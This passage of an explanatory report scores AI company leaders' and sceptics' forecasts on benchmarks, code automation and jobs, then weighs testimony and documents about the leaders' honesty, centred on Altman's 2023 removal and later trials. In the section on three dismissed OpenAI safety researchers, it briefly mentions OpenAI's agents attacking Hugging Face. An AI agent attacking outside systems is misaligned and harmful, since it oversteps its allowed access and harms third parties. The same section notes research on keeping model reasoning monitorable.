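| 7 | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 | 0.9 |

The confident forecaster has to be right more than seven times to score better than someone who knows nothing, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

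Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both warn about AI, once made forecasts that fit this rule. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025, so an 8% forecast scores 0.85 and a 16% forecast scores 0.71. Yudkowsky's lower score is better, but a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

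The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a more detailed forecast in January 2026, with numbers that anyone can check. She forecast models' time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she guessed the longest horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks a new one reached about 12, and in March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. METR had changed to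 a harder set of tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but her original guess looks better than she thought in March.

### What the leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies rarely give numbers like Cotra's, so readers can usually judge only whether a prediction came true. Checking the original wording also helps, because people tend to drop the hedges when they repeat someone else's prediction.

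In August 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years an AI might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In early 2026, in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel told him he had been right. But Patel said he was still unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to be able to automate much of white-collar work.

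| Leader | Where and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Essay, March 2021 | Within five years, programs would read legal documents and give medical advice | Right |
| Altman | Essay, January 2025 | In 2025, AI agents might join the workforce and change companies' output materially | Agents arrived, mainly in programming, but the wider effect is hard to find |
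| Altman | Essay, June 2025 | Systems that can find new insights would likely arrive in 2026 | Right |
| Altman | Livestream, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant was plausible by September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Amodei | Patel's podcast, August 2023 | In two or three years, AI might seem like an educated person for an hour | Right |
| Amodei | Essay, October 2024 | AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields could come as early as 2026 | Not yet in full |
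| Amodei | Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Late at Anthropic, and later elsewhere |
| Amodei | Axios, May 2025 | Within one to five years, AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | Open until 2030, with little sign of it so far |
| Hassabis | Davos, January 2025 | Drugs designed with AI by his company Isomorphic Labs would, he hoped, be in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | Missed, and he moved the date to the end of 2026 |
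| Hassabis | CBS interview, April 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Open until 2035 |
| Musk | Press call, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk | Tesla event, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed |
| Musk | New York Times interview, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in less than five years | Missed |
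| Musk | Interview on X, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg | Joe Rogan's podcast, January 2025 | In 2025, Meta and others would probably have AI that could write code like a mid-level engineer | Roughly right for well-defined tasks |
| Huang | Stanford, March 2024 | In about five years, AI would do well on any test people could set it | Open until 2029, and well advanced on written exams |

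### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's prediction about code has attracted the most argument, partly because he didn't specify whose code he meant. He made it on 10 March 2025, and it should have come true by September that year.

Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code was far off for the software industry as a whole. The Information asked Claude, which is made by Amodei's own company, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is not strong evidence, but ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also found that the industry-wide change had not happened.

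Amodei had a better case if he meant Anthropic. In the autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic, but then added that it held on many teams, not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded, partly from conversations with employees, that the figure was about 90% on a minority of teams and nearer 50% for the whole company. Redwood counted only code that staff had added to a shared codebase. Including scripts run once and thrown away would have brought the figure closer to 90%.

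Redwood also worked out how to score a prediction that came without a probability. Someone who expects something in three to six months probably thinks it is about 65% likely to happen within six. It had not happened, so the Brier score is 0.65 squared, or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Redwood expected the real figure to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months.

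That was probably about right. Early in 2026 Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. A technology blogger had saved the prediction for a year, hoping to laugh at it, but concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Amodei's prediction was several months too early, but many of the people who mocked him expected it to be off by many years.

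The prediction also mattered less than it seemed to. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in one sense. Amodei agreed that the share of lines AI writes is a "very weak criterion". He described a series of harder ones, in which AI writes all the code, then does 90% of a software engineer's whole job, then all of it, and finally cuts the demand for engineers by 90%. Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

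Zuckerberg's prediction was even harder to check, because only Meta could say whether it came true. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him as saying in April 2025 that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project in the next year.

### Entry-level jobs

Amodei's prediction about jobs has fared worse, although it runs until May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so even 10% unemployment would mean another ten million people out of work.

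The most awkward evidence comes from his own company, Anthropic. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which Peter McCrory summed up 18 months of the company's economic research. McCrory found no material rise in unemployment caused by AI. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, though they should have been the first to suffer if AI were already replacing people wholesale.

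Hiring has weakened among young people, the part of the workforce Amodei was most worried about. McCrory agrees that it has softened in the jobs most exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*, a Stanford paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline there.

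These studies fit a modest version of the prediction, in which AI makes it harder to get a first job, but they don't yet support the version with 10–20% unemployment. Amodei's view has shifted back and forth. In January 2026 he called AI a general substitute for human labour. In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and get ten times as much done. In June he again warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

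McCrory's own prediction is easier to check. In July 2026 he wrote that he didn't expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment in a year's time.

### Musk's dates

Musk has the worst record of the six. He said in 2019 that he was sure about the robotaxis, which amounts to a probability near 100%. Because the prediction failed, its Brier score is near 1, the worst possible. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car. Musk was wrong about when Tesla would do it, but others were right that cars could drive themselves. Google's sister company Waymo has carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020.

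His dates for superhuman AI have followed a similar course. In 2020 he said it was less than five years away, in 2024 less than two, and at Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. A fair score has to count the earlier dates, because anyone who keeps predicting "soon" will eventually be right if it happens at all. He was also right that rockets could land and fly again when much of the space industry doubted it. He is better at judging what is possible than when it will arrive, but people deciding how fast to prepare for AI need to know the timing.

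### The sceptics' record

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known critic of the leaders' forecasts. He and others who expected less of AI have also made predictions, which should be judged by the same rules.

| Sceptic | When | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | January 2022 | No model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
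| Gary Marcus | March 2022 | Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, "is hitting a wall" | No date, but models have improved enormously |
| Gary Marcus | December 2024 | AI would not manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Gary Marcus | January 2025 | No AGI in 2025, whatever Musk said | Right |

In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus argued that deep learning alone would never be reliable or truthful, and that researchers would have to combine it with older methods that follow explicit rules. He can point out that models still make things up, and that the best ones now run programs and proof checkers to catch their own mistakes. But the title suggested to most readers that progress was about to slow, and GPT-4 came out a year later and was a clear improvement on earlier models.

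Marcus's 2024 prediction is a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do tasks ranging from following the plot of a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does. The bet therefore makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20 divided by 22).

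Claims that progress had stalled were especially common in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many people. ryan_greenblatt (2025) checked them against METR's measurements in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that horizons might leap to eight hours by then, and they had not. But they were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 before that, so AI had not stopped improving. By November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days.

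These figures are uncertain, but the doubling time, which matters most for this dispute, is less uncertain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

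Results in mathematics have counted even more strongly against the sceptics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's harms, and Emily Bender argued in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked (*主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*). In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, was proved with the help of AI. That proof is new by any standard, and it makes Altman's prediction about new insights look cautious.

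### What models can do and what people do with them

Apart from Musk, the leaders have been much better at predicting what models could do than how fast work and the economy would change. Altman was right about medical advice and new insights, and Amodei was right about conversation and roughly right about code. But companies' output did not visibly jump in 2025, unemployment has not risen, and Isomorphic's drugs were late to reach patients.

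People who think AI is dangerous have made the same mistake as people who sell it. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at reading scans within five years. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but ten years later hospitals are still short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

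This is partly because the people who run labs see new models months before anyone else and have scaling laws to guide them, but have no similar guide to what a hospital's lawyers will allow. Amodei told Patel he was at least 90% sure that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and about 50% sure that it would take only one to three. He was less sure how long AI would then take to earn trillions of dollars, and could imagine anything from one year to five. A big company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security staff, and then explain it to thousands of employees.

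Amodei's cautious prediction about Anthropic's revenue has held up. At the start of 2026 the company was earning about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold in each of the previous two years. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat but stay very fast. By the third quarter Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $67 billion a year, so some kinds of economic change have been quick.

Patel attributes the rest to the models' limits. He called talk of slow adoption "cope", an excuse people make when the model can't do the job. He argued that companies go to great trouble to hire people, and that an AI that could do the same work would be easier to take on because it can read every company document in minutes. McCrory's research partly supports him, since it found no job on the US Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task.

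If Patel is right, the leaders were also too optimistic about ability, but their favourite tests don't show it. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and training works best on such tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They are improving at these tasks too, and METR rates the best designs of recent models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" it a year earlier.

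Figures from inside the labs also suggest that AI has progressed more slowly than predicted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from METR's measurements had predicted tasks 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The prediction in *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway progress published in 2025, was more than 100 times too long.

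On another measure, though, AI progress is ahead of that scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. He puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Early in the year Amodei had told Patel that AI was speeding up such work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before, and that the effect would snowball, which it seems to have done. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, however, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

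Both comparisons could be right. A model that fails most long, messy jobs can still double a laboratory's speed if the staff know which jobs to give it.

### Why such lists mislead

The 16 predictions by leaders in the table are well-known ones, so the share that came true is weak evidence of how often these men are right in general. People remember Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis because he was so wrong, and the companies' admirers repeat Altman's and Amodei's successes.

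Some of the leaders' most famous statements are too vague to mark right or wrong. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which could mean 2030 or 2038. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes his remark in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The word usually means a point beyond which technology changes too fast for people to follow, and there is no agreed test for whether that has happened.

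Leaders can also make their own predictions come true. When Altman set the goal of an AI research intern by September 2026, he called it part of the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Altman then announced that "we now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). OpenAI chose the goal, did the work and judged the result, so meeting the deadline is a sign of good planning rather than skill at forecasting. Redwood noticed a milder form of this at Anthropic, where staff may have used Claude for as much code as possible partly to learn how to use it, which would have raised the percentage of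 code written by Claude.

A prediction can look wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent the outcome. This would happen if Amodei's warnings of job losses led governments and companies to act in time to save the jobs.

People lead AI labs partly because their early bets succeeded, and this is the hardest bias to correct for when judging their predictions. In 2019, Amodei thought there was about a 50% chance that simply making models bigger would keep working, and he built his career on that bet. If 100 people each made three such bets at even odds, about 12 would win all three by luck, and those 12 would be the ones running companies and giving interviews. The leaders who bet on bigger models before most researchers did may well have understood something that others missed. But a long series of smaller predictions would distinguish insight from luck much better than one big success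 does.

More of the leaders' predictions can be checked soon. Anthropic has said it expects AI at the level of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027, though in June Amodei wrote that it was likely if current trends lasted "a year or two longer". OpenAI is aiming for a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028. In March 2025, Amodei said he was 70–80% confident of Nobel-level AI within two to four years, one of the few predictions by these leaders to include a probability. Using the midpoint of 75%, his Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.06 if it arrives by March 2029 and 0.56 if it does not.

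## What colleagues, documents and courts say about the leaders' honesty

Failed forecasts are poor evidence of dishonesty, so the case against a leader has to rest on documents and on what his colleagues say. Messages written before anyone expected a lawsuit are especially useful. Sworn testimony is also valuable, since a witness who lies risks prosecution. Readers can ask what a named accuser stands to gain, but they have to rely on the journalist's judgement when the accuser is anonymous. Accusations from rivals need extra support, which is a problem here because many of the people who know these men best now compete with them.

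There is far more evidence about Altman than about the others, mainly because his own board dismissed him and Musk later sued him.

### "Not consistently candid"

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They gave no examples. Some people on the board's side now accept that they followed bad legal advice when they said so little, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*.

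After OpenAI's board removed Altman, roughly 95% of employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within five days. The letter is weak evidence of his honesty, because most of the staff had not seen what the board had seen, and his removal had put at risk a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

Toner explained her reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI. Public filings show that Altman legally owned the fund until 2024, but not what he told the board about it. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary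 and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported an example that is easier to check. Altman had told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

Altman wanted Toner off the board, so she was not a neutral observer. Her paper had praised Anthropic, and Sutskever later testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He also recalled that she was the director most in favour of a merger with Anthropic, which the board discussed the weekend after it dismissed Altman. But a wish to help Anthropic cannot explain the whole board's decision, because Sutskever also voted to remove Altman and was "very unhappy" about the merger idea.

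### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Before the vote, Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He described this under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

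OpenAI's lawyer exposed several weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the colleagues whose experiences he described, and when the lawyer asked why, he said it "didn't occur to me". He had written that the start-up investor Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever called the board's process rushed and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But he did not withdraw the accusation, and when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one central episode, he said no.

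Murati gave her own account of the safety panel episode in video testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the panel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

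This is probably the strongest piece of evidence against Altman, because it is first-hand, sworn and specific, and it concerns safety. But Sutskever's memo is not independent evidence of the episode, because his information about it came from her. Suppose people are four times as likely to make an accusation if it is true as if it is false. Three independent accusations would then multiply the odds that it is true by 64 (4 × 4 × 4), but if two of the three people are repeating what the third told them, the odds rise only fourfold.

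Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever runs another, Safe Superintelligence, but both made their complaints in 2023, before either company existed. When Sutskever testified, he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, so he had financial reasons to protect it.

Sutskever and Murati both supported Altman's return in 2023. Sutskever said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati gave a similar reason, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. They could believe without contradiction that he was dishonest and that OpenAI would collapse without him.

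Some of what Sutskever called lying could be described more mildly. For example, he said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have meant to deceive one of them, or he may have agreed with each to avoid an argument.

### The review that the public has not seen

As part of the deal that brought Altman back, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary, which said that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

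That does not mean WilmerHale found that he had been honest. A board can be free to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and WilmerHale found that this board had acted within its discretion. It also concluded that the board had accurately given its reasons when it said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid. But it criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

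The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI's new directors relied on this finding in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley criticised the company in the Economist (Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024)). The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggested, because a director who learns that the chief executive misdescribed a safety approval may stop trusting him even if they think the product is harmless.

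OpenAI did not release a full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked into the safety panel episode or what it concluded. Altman has said that the new directors heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. In a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable.

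### Altman's word against the paperwork

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He wrote of the threat to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Days later Vox published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back shares. OpenAI apologised, dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

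The signature proves that Altman had the chance to know about the clause, but not that he read it. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. His statement was therefore either false or an admission that he had not looked closely at the terms on which his company silenced people. In April 2025 Todor Markov, one of 12 former employees who asked the judge in Musk's case to hear their views, told the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was working at Anthropic by then.

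Before May 2024, hardly anyone who had left OpenAI criticised Altman by name. These agreements meant that many of them would have risked a fortune by doing so, so their silence is not evidence that they were content.

In a smaller example, Altman told US senators in May 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI". He owned no shares directly, but he had a tiny indirect stake through a Y Combinator fund, and a fully candid witness would have mentioned it.

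### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They spoke to more than 100 people, including Altman several times, and obtained hundreds of pages of internal records. The records included Sutskever's memos and notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

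The reporters described an accumulation of episodes but found no single piece of conclusive proof. They retold several of the episodes in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Farrow said most of their sources had found that they could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Colleagues remembered him claiming to be a champion table tennis player, then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim had probably been a joke.

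Other episodes mattered more:

- Altman once accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, then both at OpenAI, of working against him, and named another executive as his source. The executive came in and denied having said it. According to someone who was there, Altman then denied having made the claim.
- In early 2026, when the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position while privately negotiating to replace it.
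- OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to some of its technology on the same day as it announced a deal with Amazon that Microsoft executives thought broke them. Microsoft later said it trusted OpenAI to understand its legal obligations.

Some of these episodes are stronger evidence than others. The Pentagon negotiations would be easy to check against dates and documents, but a company can agree with a rival's principles and still want the rival's contract. The Microsoft dispute may be a disagreement about what a contract means. The argument with the Amodeis includes the clearest accusation of lying, but it depends on people's memories of a heated meeting. The Amodeis soon left to found a competitor, and Sutskever's memo also recorded that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Amodei's notes predate Anthropic, which makes them more useful than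 anything he might write about Altman now, but he was already involved in a power struggle when he wrote them.

Much of the article relies on anonymous sources, as the NonZero Newsletter noted. People who fear a powerful company have good reason to withhold their names, and Farrow and Marantz could compare their accounts with documents. But 100 interviewees chosen by reporters are not a random sample of the people who have worked with Altman, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems.

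Rivals, government officials and investors repeatedly told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had committed serious misconduct in his private life. The reporters spent months investigating the most persistent of these claims and found no evidence for it. Farrow said that some of the material came from intermediaries whom Musk had paid. Musk declined an interview, though his representatives responded to some of the findings. Many well-placed people had repeated an unsupported claim as common knowledge, which is a reason to be careful with what else insiders say about Altman.

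Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary" in a blog post written just after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. He said he was not proud of "being conflict-averse", which had caused great pain for him and OpenAI, or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the post at length. In the quoted passages, he apologises to people he has hurt but does not dispute any particular episode. He told the article's reporters that his views had changed with circumstances, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that he used to stress AI's dangers and now stresses its benefits.

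Farrow believes the explanation about avoiding conflict and said he did not come away thinking Altman was a villain. A former director told him that Altman believes his shifting sales pitches as he makes them. If so, Altman is not quite a liar, but that would not have helped OpenAI's board. Directors who ask whether the safety panel has approved a model need the correct answer, whether or not the chief executive believes what he tells them.

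### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a business and betraying the charitable purpose for which he had helped to found it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) observed that the case tested whether either Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" for removing Altman, but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman told the jury that he did not accept this picture of him, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The accusations and his denial were both made under oath, but his general statement about his own character is harder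 to disprove than Murati's claim about the safety panel, which is specific enough to check with Kwon.

Musk did not come across as fully candid either. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about his early emails, Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me", and the judge had to step in to get an answer, according to PBS. Nadella testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment, although Nadella had billions of dollars at stake in the answer. Musk did answer "Partly", against his own interest, when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had trained Grok on the answers of OpenAI's models.

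On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not need to decide whether Altman had deceived him. The verdict therefore does not vindicate Altman's honesty. But it does count against the idea that Altman hid the truth from Musk for years, because such deadlines usually run from the time when a person knew, or should have known, that someone had wronged him.

### Three dismissed safety researchers

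In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, they denied mishandling anything (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)).

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI responded that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that his superiors had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working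 with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a real rule, and OpenAI might have enforced it more harshly because the disclosures were embarrassing. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how the company had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety. All three researchers gave their names, which counts in their favour, but they also have reputations to defend. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish confidential messages, but without details the public cannot check its claims. In Chan's account neither side says what part Altman played, so the case is weaker evidence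 about him than about his company.

The researchers also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the public will learn less about OpenAI from its staff, much as it did under the exit agreements.

### Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Hassabis

The other leaders or their companies have also made statements that turned out to be false, misleading or exaggerated.

| Who | Statement | What the record shows | Reply or outcome |
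|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | In 2018, that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's shareholders | He had no binding deal, and a judge later ruled the statement false and reckless | He said he believed Saudi Arabia's state fund would pay, and a jury found him not liable to investors |
| Tesla | In a 2016 video, that the car was driving itself and the driver was there only for legal reasons | A senior engineer testified that the team had mapped the route beforehand and that drivers had taken over in test runs | He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy |
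| Musk | In 2023, that he had given OpenAI about $100 million | His contributions came to about $44 million | He later said it was around $50 million |
| Facebook, now Meta | For two years, that outsiders "may" misuse its users' data | The US securities regulator alleged that it already knew the firm behind Cambridge Analytica's data had done so | It paid $100 million without admitting or denying the charge |
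| Meta | In April 2025, that its Llama 4 model ranked near the top of a popular chatbot league table | The version that earned the ranking was not the one Meta released | Meta had labelled that version experimental, and denied training its models on test questions |
| Google | In a December 2023 video, that Gemini could apparently chat in real time about what it saw | Google had made the video with still images and typed prompts | It said the prompts and answers were real, and the video's description mentioned some of the editing |

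Musk has the worst record of these four leaders, including the only statement in the table that a judge has ruled false. That statement was about a car company's finances, but he has been just as careless with figures about AI, as the claim about his donations shows. He did correct the donation claim himself.

The evidence about Zuckerberg mostly concerns his company. Yann LeCun, who had just left Meta to start his own company, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that staff had "fudged" the Llama 4 results "a little bit". He also said that Zuckerberg was furious and lost confidence in everyone involved, which implies that his staff had misled him too.

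Amodei exaggerated when he said that his prediction about AI-written code had come true at Anthropic, but he qualified the remark almost immediately. A more serious complaint about him resembles the one against Altman. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than GPT-4, several people in the AI safety community said Amodei had given them the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic had not promised this publicly, so the complaint depends on memories of private conversations.

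Anthropic also had secrecy clauses. In July 2024 a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that some severance agreements had stopped former employees from criticising the company, and that some had been unclear about whether people could mention this restriction. He said Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic offered people money for their silence, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away shares they had already earned, but both practices kept outsiders from hearing criticism.

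The record on Hassabis is the thinnest. He introduced Gemini on the day Google published the video, but there is no good public evidence that he knew how his colleagues had made it, and no former colleague has given sworn testimony comparable to Murati's. That is mildly reassuring after 16 years in charge of a large laboratory, but no jury has seen DeepMind's internal messages. Altman's private conduct became public because his board split, a billionaire sued him and two reporters spent more than a year on the story. It is unclear whether Hassabis or Amodei would come out of similar scrutiny much better than Altman did.

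## Whether the companies have kept their safety promises

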